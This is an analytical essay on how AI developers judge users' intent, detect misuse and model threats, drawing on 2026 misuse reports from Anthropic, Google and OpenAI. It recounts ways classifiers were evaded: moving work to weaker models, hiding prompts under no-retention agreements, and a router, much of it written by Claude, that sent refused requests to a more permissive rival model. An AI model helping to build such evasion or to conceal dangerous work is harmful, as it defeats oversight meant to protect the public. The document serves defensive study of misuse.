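Sebastian Rosato (2015) argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. A piece published by Harvard's Belfer Center explains that this is because plans are private, and even in open democracies the few people who know them can lie. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* In earlier work that Yarhi-Milo cites, Charles Glaser had argued that a state's military build-up can show a rival that the state wants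 to expand for reasons other than its own security.

However much a state's capabilities reveal about its intent, an AI user's capabilities reveal less. A missile force is expensive, takes years to build and has few peaceful uses, so building one reveals something about its owner. A subscription to a capable model reveals almost nothing, because millions of people have one and nearly all use it for ordinary work.

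### Four levels of knowledge

What a developer knows about intent ranges from nothing to the adversary's name and history. Different decisions become reasonable as the developer learns more.

| What the developer knows | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|
| Nothing about intent | Which abilities to test, what the model refuses everyone, how well to protect the weights, whether to release them |
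| What a class of adversary has attempted before | Which threat scenarios to prepare for first, where to monitor most closely, which features require proof of identity |
| Behaviour seen on the platform | Whether to block an answer, call in an investigator, or restrict or ban an account |
| Attributed intelligence from a government or another firm | Whether to pursue a whole network of accounts, warn victims, involve the police or name the adversary in public |

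Developers can do much of the work on a new model without knowing what users intend. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out three stages for judging how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose: plausibility, performance and observed use. Researchers first have to decide which malicious purposes to examine, so the framework can't help with one that nobody has thought of.

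At the plausibility stage, researchers play the adversary and test whether they can get the system to do the harmful task even once. A failure is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have brought it out. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, under which a system that comes close is treated as capable of the task.

At the performance stage, researchers ask how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, and how much uplift it provides. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students got a chatbot to name four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. A developer can infer something about the likelihood of misuse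 from performance, since an adversary has little reason to choose a tool that works no better than what they already have. But the developer can only use this to predict which tool a malicious person would choose, not to estimate how many malicious people there are.

Evidence about intent has to come from observed use. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording the application, the actor and the frequency, because each can differ from what the developer expected. Developers might fear that terrorists will ask a model for a new chemical weapon, then discover them asking for help with the timing and logistics of an attack. The actor might turn out to be a poorly equipped state. Frequency matters because one person who asks once is a different problem from dozens of groups that keep asking follow-up questions.

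A developer can use such observations to build a record of what a class of adversary has attempted. The record can mislead, since detected cases may differ from undetected ones and people who ignored an older model may take up a better one. Analysts also tend to assume that adversaries will act as the analysts would. Goldstein and Sastry recount that American officials in the 1980s worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Even an accurate record supports decisions only about groups. If extortion gangs favour coding agents, the developer has reason to monitor coding agents closely, but not to suspect any particular programmer.

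A developer can learn more about an individual's intent from their behaviour on the platform. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tenders. Each of these requests looked mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly presented the arrangements as a way round European trade controls. Few adversaries state their intent so openly. In another case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

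According to Anthropic, actors who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. A developer that relies on such statements to detect misuse will therefore mostly catch careless actors.

Attributed intelligence connects activity to a known person or group, and is most useful when that group has a history. Anthropic linked one espionage operation to Russia, and said its attribution agreed with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Microsoft had published a report on one of the operation's methods in July 2026. The operation had more than 20 targets, many of them Ukrainian government bodies or firms that supply parts for military drones. A developer that knows it is dealing with such a group has little reason to think a request for help with a login page is innocent. It can infer much less about intent from knowing that a user is at a large state university,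 where colleagues in the same building may be working on vaccines, crops or weapons.

In the 2026 cases that Anthropic describes, firms shared information case by case. Anthropic told other AI developers when an adversary was also using their models, and informed authorities where it thought this appropriate. It gave Apple and Google details of the dating apps' store accounts and published some of the network addresses involved. It also has the private information-sharing agreements that Klein mentioned after GTG-1002. Goldstein and Sastry would add anonymous reporting to a trusted third party, because firms may otherwise keep embarrassing incidents to themselves.

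All these examples concern information that a developer gives away. To learn what an adversary intends, the developer needs information from others, above all from governments that can intercept messages or recruit informants. A government may refuse to share what it knows, because a warning specific enough to act on can also expose its source.

### The base-rate problem

Without outside intelligence, a developer has to infer malice from behaviour, and this is difficult because malicious users are rare. If a service has 10 million users, 100 of them malicious, and its detector flags 90 per cent of malicious users and 0.1 per cent of honest ones, it will flag 90 malicious users and about 10,000 honest ones. Only about 0.9 per cent of the flagged users are malicious.

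If *b* is the share of users who are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged user is malicious is:

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Catching more malicious users would barely increase the share of flagged users who are malicious, which would reach only 1 per cent even if the detector caught every one. Cutting false alarms by 90 per cent would raise the share to about 8 per cent. For half of all flagged users to be malicious, the detector could wrongly flag only about 9 honest users in a million.

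A second check can achieve much more. If investigators examine everyone the detector flagged, with the same error rates and independently of the first result, they keep 81 malicious users and 10 honest ones, so 89 per cent of the remaining suspects are malicious. Real checks are seldom independent, however. Both the detector and the investigator may misclassify a professional security tester as malicious because the tester's work looks like an intrusion.

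The developer can also apply the detector to a narrower group. If 1 in 1,000 users in that group is malicious, about 47 per cent of the users the detector flags will be malicious. A group's record therefore helps in judging its members, although honest members will come under suspicion more often than other people.

How much certainty the developer needs depends on what it plans to do. Even if the chance that a user is malicious is only 0.9 per cent, it can reasonably withhold one dangerous answer or ask somebody to review the account. Banning 10,000 honest people to remove 90 malicious ones is much harder to justify, and the police could do little with a list of all 10,090 names.

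A developer knows none of the three rates well. The base rate includes malicious users it has never caught, and measuring the detection rate requires a set of users already known to be malicious. Developers can more easily test a classifier on requests that experts have labelled dangerous, but this measures how well it recognises dangerous content, which an honest scientist may have good reason to request.

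### Five biology cases

Anthropic published five such cases in September 2026 without naming the institutions or countries. The users were working scientists whose research was *dual-use*, meaning the same results could be used for medicine or weapons.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work might help vaccine developers or weapon makers. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

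In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The researcher worked in a credible institutional setting but hid their location and used an automatically generated email name. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design.

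In the third case, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The stated aim was to learn which genes help a family of viruses resist the immune system, and the plan involved weakening a virus. The classifiers did not block the work, although the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen a virus.

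The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also included starting points for molecules that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in quarterly progress reports vague. The classifier mostly did not interfere in either case, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

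Anthropic wrote of the five scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It added that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. If misuse means deliberate use to cause harm, none of the five cases has been shown to be misuse, although they appear under the heading of biological misuse.

A suspicious detail is evidence of malice only if malicious users show it more often than honest ones. Scientists in a country without legal access to Claude have to hide their location to use it, whatever they are studying, so hiding it is weak evidence of their purpose. Working at a military institute is somewhat stronger evidence, though armies also pay for defensive medicine. The request for vague progress reports is probably the strongest evidence, but researchers also keep secrets from rivals. If weapons researchers are four times as likely as others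 to make such a request, it raises an initial probability of 1 in 1,000 that the user is a weapons researcher to about 1 in 250, which is enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation.

Scientists working on a weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them. In a programme like that, the people who intend harm are the ones who commission the work, and they may never use the model.

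Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Such rules let a developer remove an account without proving malice, but they apply equally to an honest scientist in the same country.

### What the developer cannot see

The five cases also show how much can happen out of the developer's sight. In the third case, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its behaviour was a mixture of theirs. Sometimes the users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models. A developer may therefore study the account holder's purpose when the person with the dangerous purpose is somebody else.

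Some business customers have agreements that the provider will not keep their prompts or the model's answers. These agreements protect trade secrets and patient data, but the platform in the first case used one to hide what its scientists were asking. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read the conversation later.

Adversaries can also move to another firm's model. The same platform's developers built a mechanism that identified requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Their tests failed if any such request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the task as a remedy for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. When dangerous requests drop, a developer therefore cannot tell from its own logs whether the adversary has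 given up or moved the work elsewhere.

A developer receives no logs when someone runs downloaded weights. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build targeting software also ran a model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not monitor it. Journalists and other outside investigators can sometimes supply the missing information by watching criminal forums or studying leaked messages, as Goldstein and Sastry suggest, but they usually learn about a project after it has begun.

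Anthropic concludes that developers need to verify users and their institutions, and to retain some data. Both measures would help, but retained data exposes honest customers if it leaks, and checking institutions favours scientists at famous universities over those at places the developer has never heard of.

### The argument for planning on capability alone

If intent is so hard to learn, a developer might do better to leave it out of its planning. The argument has five premises:

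1. A developer must choose its main safeguards before it knows who will use the model.
2. Adversaries can hide their intent, and the most capable ones hide it best.
3. Intent can change faster than a developer can build safeguards.
4. A developer can measure capability by testing.
5. For the worst harms, preparing for an adversary who never comes costs less than being unprepared for one who does.

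The developer should therefore prepare for anyone the model would make capable of causing the harm, without estimating whether that person wants to cause it.

The premise about timing is hard to dispute, particularly for open-weight models. The claim about hidden intent is true of careful adversaries, though the Moscow procurement manager shows that even a professional may write everything down. Intent can change quickly, as the German general's did, but the wish to cause mass death is probably more stable than his choice of road.

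The claim about testing is too strong, because the danger depends on what an adversary can do with a model, and tests measure only what the model can do. Kehm insisted that a capability exists only in relation to particular circumstances, including the opposition it will meet.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about costs. Suppose a safeguard would cost honest users $10 million in lost work and would reliably prevent a harm of $10 billion. It is worth having if the chance of that harm is above 1 in 1,000. If the harm is instead a $1 million fraud, the safeguard isn't worth having even when the fraud is certain. So the developer can disregard intent only where the harm is so large, or the safeguard so cheap, that any believable estimate of intent would lead to the same decision. In all other cases, it needs at least a rough estimate of intent.

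Opponents of the argument answer that very few capable people want to cause mass harm. Many biologists have dangerous knowledge and spend their careers treating disease. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Suppose a model makes 100,000 more people capable of a catastrophe, and 1 person in 10 million would attempt one. The expected number of new adversaries is 0.01. A developer that plans on capability alone prepares for 100,000 adversaries, and its caution leads it to refuse honest researchers' questions and delay their work.

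The best reply is that the historical record comes from a world in which few people had the capability. Somebody who wanted to cause a catastrophe but knew they would fail may never have tried, leaving no trace. The record would then understate how many people would act if a model made success likely, and it would omit the opportunists altogether. Even at the same rate of 1 in 10 million, there would be 50 adversaries if a model made 500 million people capable. On this view, the developer should worry more about how many people the model makes capable than about the rate, because it can at least investigate the number but can't measure the rate.

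Those who want to include intent can accept all of this and still object that capability planners rely on intent without admitting it. A capable model could help with countless harmful acts, and developers test whether it can help with biological weapons and network intrusion partly because they believe somebody wants that help. A developer that ignored intent would have no reason to prioritise these over other acts that would do as much damage. It would also run into Kirtland's problem of needing superior forces, since preparing for adversaries who may not exist would leave its staff less time to counter the extortion gangs and spies already using the model.

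The capability argument is convincing for a few extreme harms that are hard to reverse, and for the decision to release weights. For everything else, a developer has to rely on the record of what each class of adversary has attempted, and allow for the uncertainty of that record when ranking campaigns. For advanced biology, Anthropic favours a third course, in which filters block the most dangerous content for most users and scientists can apply for access. Applicants have to show that they are legitimate, so the developer no longer has to prove malice. This should stop most impostors, but a Biopreparat scientist could have applied with excellent references and an honest description of the work as they understood it.

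## What reports of detected misuse show

The accounts a developer has banned are its first record of what adversaries have attempted. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. Anthropic banned more accounts that year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to show which techniques the user had attempted.

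They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the ATT&CK database, which groups techniques under 14 tactics, or purposes, such as getting into a network or hiding from its defenders. The accounts yielded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, spanning all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques.

Most of these 832 users wanted help preparing an attack. Sixty-nine per cent used the model to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and 65 per cent to disguise files or code. Only 54 users (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to others inside a network they had already entered.

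The researchers also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Risk was only weakly correlated with skill (0.28) and with the number of techniques (0.27). These correlations mean that skill alone could account for about 8 per cent of the variation in risk, and the number of techniques alone for about 7 per cent. Risk scores were similar for users of the chat interface, the programming interface and the coding agent.

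### How the risk score works

The score adds three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas, such as Singer's, multiply their terms, so a single zero makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that cases remain visible when one component is missing or unclear.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally.

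| Actor | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Added, out of 100 | Multiplied, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who accidentally makes an attack program that can spread by itself | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50 | 0 |
| Malware author with no known victim | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Extortionist in the middle of a small attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

Multiplication hides the beginner and the malware author, and a developer would want to know about both. The model gave the beginner dangerous help that it might give to somebody malicious tomorrow, and the malware author may find a victim next week. (The real score would probably treat the malware author more severely than the table does, since it counts potential impact.)

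Addition also has a defect. All three cases get 50, but the beginner's calls for a change to the safeguards, the malware author's for a ban, and the extortionist's for a warning to the victim. A developer that keeps only the total cannot tell which response a case needs.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the total also can't predict whether an attack will succeed. None of the three components measures the target's defences, so an actor can score highly while attacking a system whose operators have already fixed the weakness. A score of 80 doesn't mean twice the probability or twice the damage of a score of 40, so adding up the scores doesn't give an estimate of expected losses. The score is safest to use on accounts already judged malicious, because an honest security tester who gets a lot of help from the model and works on a hospital's network could score as highly as the beginner in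 the table.

The study's finding about lateral movement is partly a product of its scoring. The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and the researchers call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But they also give it one of the highest weights in the score, so those accounts would tend to score higher anyway. They avoided this circularity for skill by removing it from the score before calculating the correlation.

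### Testing the study's conclusions

The weak correlation with skill supports the narrow conclusion that an investigator with a queue of suspicious accounts shouldn't start with the most skilled users merely because they are skilled. It doesn't show whether skilled adversaries are more dangerous in general. Part of the score measures how much the model contributed, and skilled people need less help, so skill could raise the impact of an attack while lowering the model's contribution, and the two effects would partly cancel out. The sample of 832 accounts also leaves out skilled adversaries who hid well enough to avoid being caught.

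Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk ratings. It could produce the entire rise. Suppose 1,000 malicious accounts are active in each half of the year, 335 of them medium risk or higher, and nothing about them changes. In the first half, the developer detects 20 per cent of each group, or 67 riskier accounts and 133 low-risk ones, so riskier accounts make up 33.5 per cent of detected accounts. In the second half, it still detects 20 per cent of the low-risk accounts but 51 per cent of the riskier ones. It therefore finds about 170 riskier accounts and 133 low-risk ones, and the riskier share rises to 56 per cent. Total detections also grow by half, so misuse appears to have surged.

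The best evidence for a real change is the shift in what users asked for. Between the two halves of the study, observations of account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent. Capability development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. This fits the researchers' view that adversaries are moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but better detection of intruders inside networks would produce the same pattern. Anthropic could partly settle the question by running its newest detectors over logs from the first half, if it still has them.

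Later figures will be even harder to interpret. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores, so it should find more high-risk accounts even if the actual number stays the same.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described, whereas few of the 832 accounts had used a model inside a network. The September cases are more recent, which may explain some of the difference. But Anthropic also chose them as its "most notable and novel" cases and warned that they "aren't typical misuse", so treating them as typical would greatly overestimate how often adversaries let a model run an attack.

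### Google's and OpenAI's reports

Google can see attacks that don't involve its own models because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. The company's threat intelligence group published its latest quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on 16 November. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, the group drew on Mandiant's investigations, its tracking of known attackers and data from Google's platforms.

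The most striking discovery was a program called exploit_agent, which turned newly published security patches into attacks and launched them without human involvement. Stolen data on the same server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* describes this as the first time Google had identified attackers who automated the whole process of finding and exploiting weaknesses.

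Google also counts published software vulnerabilities and working exploits, which no AI developer could count from its own accounts. Both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed, rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. These totals don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. Some of it may come from defenders, who also use models to find flaws and then publish them.

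OpenAI mostly reports individual operations. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) included case studies of two scams and four covert influence operations. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in real publications. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved or who ultimately ran them.

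Two operations are a tiny part of OpenAI's enforcement. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI takes action against thousands or tens of thousands of accounts every week just for attempts to copy its models. It chooses which cases to publish partly by how interesting they are. In August it reported a Russian campaign centred on a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the campaign had apparently reached small audiences but stood out for its "elaborate construction".

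| Publication | Evidence | What it counts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | Banned Claude accounts | Accounts and techniques | Only accounts with detailed evidence |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Investigations of Claude users | Operations | Cases chosen as notable and novel |
| Google, November 2026 | Break-in investigations, tracking of known groups, platform data | Incidents, groups, tools, software flaws | Totals do not isolate the effect of AI |
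| OpenAI, October 2026 | Investigations of ChatGPT users | Influence operations | Number of accounts undisclosed |

These counts can't be added together, because one adversary may have many accounts and use several companies' models. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a Chinese espionage group used software that let it choose between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Each of the three developers could report the group as a separate case, and none would see the whole campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

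An account used for misuse may also belong to a victim. ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google found underground shops that route customers' requests through a pool of stolen accounts and charge from 10 cents to $25 per million tokens. Banning one of these accounts may stop one customer or many, possibly for no more than an hour.

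The companies agree that adversaries mostly use old methods. Google found that attackers still get in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that AI has mainly made them faster. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI concluded that AI made the two operations more efficient and their language more fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those of earlier campaigns. Logan Graham had told Congress much the same about GTG-1002. This conclusion is fairly credible because the companies reached it from different evidence about different kinds of misuse, and because it makes their AI products sound less revolutionary.

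The reports agree less about autonomy. Anthropic and Google both describe cyberattacks in which agents carry out many steps alone. The Russian operators OpenAI identified mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, produced much of the centre's published research. Developers should therefore be wary of assuming that a trend in network intrusion also applies to propaganda.

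### Whether skill still identifies state actors

Anthropic's September report says that an attack's sophistication, which investigators used to treat as a sign that a state was behind it, "has stopped being a reliable signal". The report describes a state espionage operator, a hacktivist with stolen access keys and scattered criminals. Each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in one month.

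The claim is logically sound. Suppose states are responsible for one intrusion in ten. If 80 per cent of state intrusions are sophisticated and only 5 per cent of the others are, a sophisticated intrusion has a 64 per cent chance of being a state's work. If AI raises those figures to 90 and 60 per cent, the chance falls to 14 per cent. States are no less skilled in this example, but sophistication has become much more common among other attackers.

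Anthropic's cases show that people outside state services can now do this kind of work. They can't show how many do, because a company looking for novelty would select a case like a lone hacktivist with the reach of an intelligence service. The correlation of 0.28 doesn't help estimate that number either, because it relates skill to risk and doesn't take into account who employs the attacker.

Some differences in skill may also remain visible. Google found that the freely available attack frameworks are faster but less stealthy, generating conspicuous traffic and leaving recognisable traces in their code. A quiet intrusion that lasts for months might therefore still suggest an experienced group. This sign could also become less reliable, since Google expects the tools to become stealthier, and the Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted already had agents that rebuilt its malware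 whenever a security product detected it.

Anthropic attributed that operation by other means. One operator spoke Russian, and the methods and choice of targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The choice of targets is probably the best of these clues, because an impostor can fake a language but would have to spend months stealing secrets they had no use for to fake the targeting. Even so, the targets may only show who wanted the information, since a state can also buy it from criminals.

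### Campaigns that nobody has seen

Several of the published cases came to light because somebody was careless. Google found exploit_agent on a server its operator had left open to the internet. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed their own server's address and several passwords. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian operators had used ChatGPT as a shortcut and that "in this case it helped get them caught" (KJZZ, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). If they had written their reports by hand, or with a model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had much less to find.

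Finding no misuse is strong evidence of its absence only if the developer was likely to detect it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain kind of campaign is running on its platform. If its detectors would catch such a campaign 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. If they would catch it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent.

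Google's reports show how quickly a negative finding can go out of date. In September 2026, Help Net Security quoted Google as having "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. About ten weeks later, Google announced that it had found exploit_agent. Somebody may have built the program in between, or it may already have been running in September.

Anthropic's September report contains a similar negative finding. Apart from one case of distillation, none of its misuse cases involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points out that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work, which may well explain the finding. But adversaries may also have found the cheaper models good enough, or the few who used the strongest models may have gone undetected. A developer that credits its safeguards without checking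 these other explanations might relax them or copy them to a model where they don't work.

Detected cases are most useful as proof that something can happen. One confirmed campaign shows that an adversary of that kind exists and that the method works at least some of the time. There have also been at least as many campaigns as were detected, provided that investigators counted each one once and did not mistake honest users for adversaries. A developer cannot tell from this how common the campaigns are or what share of them it catches. For campaigns it has never seen, it has to reason from what its models can do and what adversaries have tried by other means. For example, a developer with no record of anyone using its model against a water company should still prepare for such a campaign if criminals already attack water companies without AI and the model performs well on the relevant tests.

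### Independent checks

Outsiders can sometimes confirm that an event took place. The Russian operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school had held such an event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly to a news report about it. This confirmation was valuable because the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims.

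In cyber cases, the victims' side can supply similar evidence, as Microsoft's report on hotel networks did for the Russian espionage operation. GreyNoise, which monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, observed a campaign against hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in print-management software became public. It judged that a language model had probably assisted the campaign. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of systematically copying American models. This accusation supports the developers' complaints, but may rely partly on the developers' own evidence.

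Such checks can confirm an attack more easily than the model's contribution to it, because the developer keeps the prompts. Publication by another organisation doesn't always provide independent confirmation. Verizon included some of Guru and colleagues' results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but Anthropic had supplied the analysis. The developers also have commercial interests in the subject. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the November findings, promotes the company's own AI defence product. An outside auditor with access to a random sample of banned accounts, including those left out of the reports, could check both the risk ratings and the choice of cases.

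Developers could also estimate how many campaigns they miss by comparing their own list of detected campaigns with one from outside investigators, as ecologists estimate fish numbers by catching, marking and catching again. Suppose a developer has found 100 campaigns in its logs, and firms that investigate break-ins have found 50 that used its model. If 10 campaigns appear on both lists, the developer caught 20 per cent of those the investigators found. If it caught the same share of all campaigns, there were about 500. The method assumes that appearing on one list makes a campaign no more likely to appear on the other. Careless adversaries probably appear on both, so the true number would be higher than 500.

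## Listing campaigns that use the model

A record of past misuse leaves out campaigns that nobody has tried yet. To find those, analysts need a method that doesn't depend on which incidents they remember. They can work backwards from a harm, work forwards from an adversary, or start from a capability that a model has only recently gained.

An analyst can work backwards by picking a terrible outcome and asking what would have to happen just before it, then just before that. The Frontier Model Forum suggests finding such outcomes in surveys of experts and in past disasters like NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at companies around the world in 2017. Meta's safety framework uses this method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of Meta's scenarios, in which a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network without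 human help, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Working backwards keeps attention on severe harm, but it only covers outcomes that somebody has imagined, and it usually misses the harm done by thousands of small swindles.

An analyst working forwards starts with a known adversary and asks where a model would fit into what it already does. This is easiest for groups with a long history. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of US agencies looking up the usual techniques of APT28 and APT29, two Russia-linked groups, and rehearsing their defences against those techniques. But an opportunist who would never have attacked anyone without a model has no history to look up.

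Starting from a new ability helps threat modellers identify opportunists. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models used only the picture to guess where a photograph was taken. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres over 6,000 photographs. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing places from street images, had a median error of 151 kilometres, although they saw different pictures and could look around the scene. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts' time has often protected people from being found more than secrecy has. A threat modeller who starts from this result will soon think of stalkers and of governments hunting exiles, both of which are unlikely to appear on a list of catastrophes. This method misses abilities that developers did not think to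 test.

### Tools for describing an attack

A *kill chain* is the ordered series of steps that an attack must complete. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven steps. The attacker studies the target, prepares a weapon such as malware, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs something that stays on the system, sets up a channel to control it, and finally carries out their goal. Armed forces use a similar chain for physical targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In theory, a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one step, but attackers often skip steps or go back to earlier ones. Ee and colleagues consider the kill chain too simple for threats as varied as those from frontier AI.

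A kill chain also describes only one way to reach the goal. An *attack tree*, a method that the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, has the adversary's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it as branches. An adversary choosing between alternative branches will tend to take the one that requires the fewest resources. If a branch consists of several necessary steps, it requires the resources for all of them.

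For instance, a fraud ring might steal someone's savings by winning their trust over weeks of messages. Finding the victim costs $20, staff time $400 and laundering the money $80, for a total of $500. Taking over the victim's bank account would cost $330, so the ring uses that method instead. If a model cuts the cost of staff time to $40, the messaging scam costs $140 and the ring switches to it. A developer who had mapped only the kill chain for account takeovers would see fewer takeovers and might conclude that the ring had given up.

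STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist for finding weaknesses in software designs. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny what one did), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). An analyst who applied it to a developer's account system would probably notice that resellers can hide who is using the model. But the checklist covers harm to the system, so it can miss the great harm a scammer can do with a system that works as designed.

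MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains the ATT&CK database that Guru and colleagues used to classify the techniques of banned accounts. ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order because real intrusions don't follow one. The database draws mostly on real incidents, so it is detailed but contains little that is new. It covers only attacks on computer systems, so most of a romance fraud or a weapons project falls outside it.

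MITRE's ATLAS database covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data. Ee and colleagues distinguish the effects of such attacks on the model from effects on the world, where an adversary uses a model against someone else. When they examined ATLAS in August 2023, it had only one broad entry for effects on the world. They proposed a fuller catalogue of such misuse, with restricted access to keep attackers from using it as a manual.

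| Tool | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | In what order must the adversary do things? | Other routes to the same goal |
| Attack tree | Which routes are there, and which is cheapest? | Routes nobody thought of; how costs change |
| STRIDE | What can go wrong with each part of this system? | Who attacks and why; harm to outsiders |
| ATT&CK | Which methods do intruders use? | New methods; harm outside computer networks |
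| ATLAS | How do people attack AI systems? | Most uses of a model against others |

None of the five tells an analyst which adversaries and objectives to consider. For that, the analyst needs a list of combinations.

### A grid of 120 cells

A simple way to list these campaigns is to combine every type of adversary with every objective and every way of getting access to a model. The grid below illustrates this for a developer that keeps its weights private.

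| Adversary | Objective | Access route |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Money | Account in own name |
| Small ideological group | Secrets | Stolen or rented account |
| Criminal ring | Disruption of computer systems | Vetted access to a restricted model |
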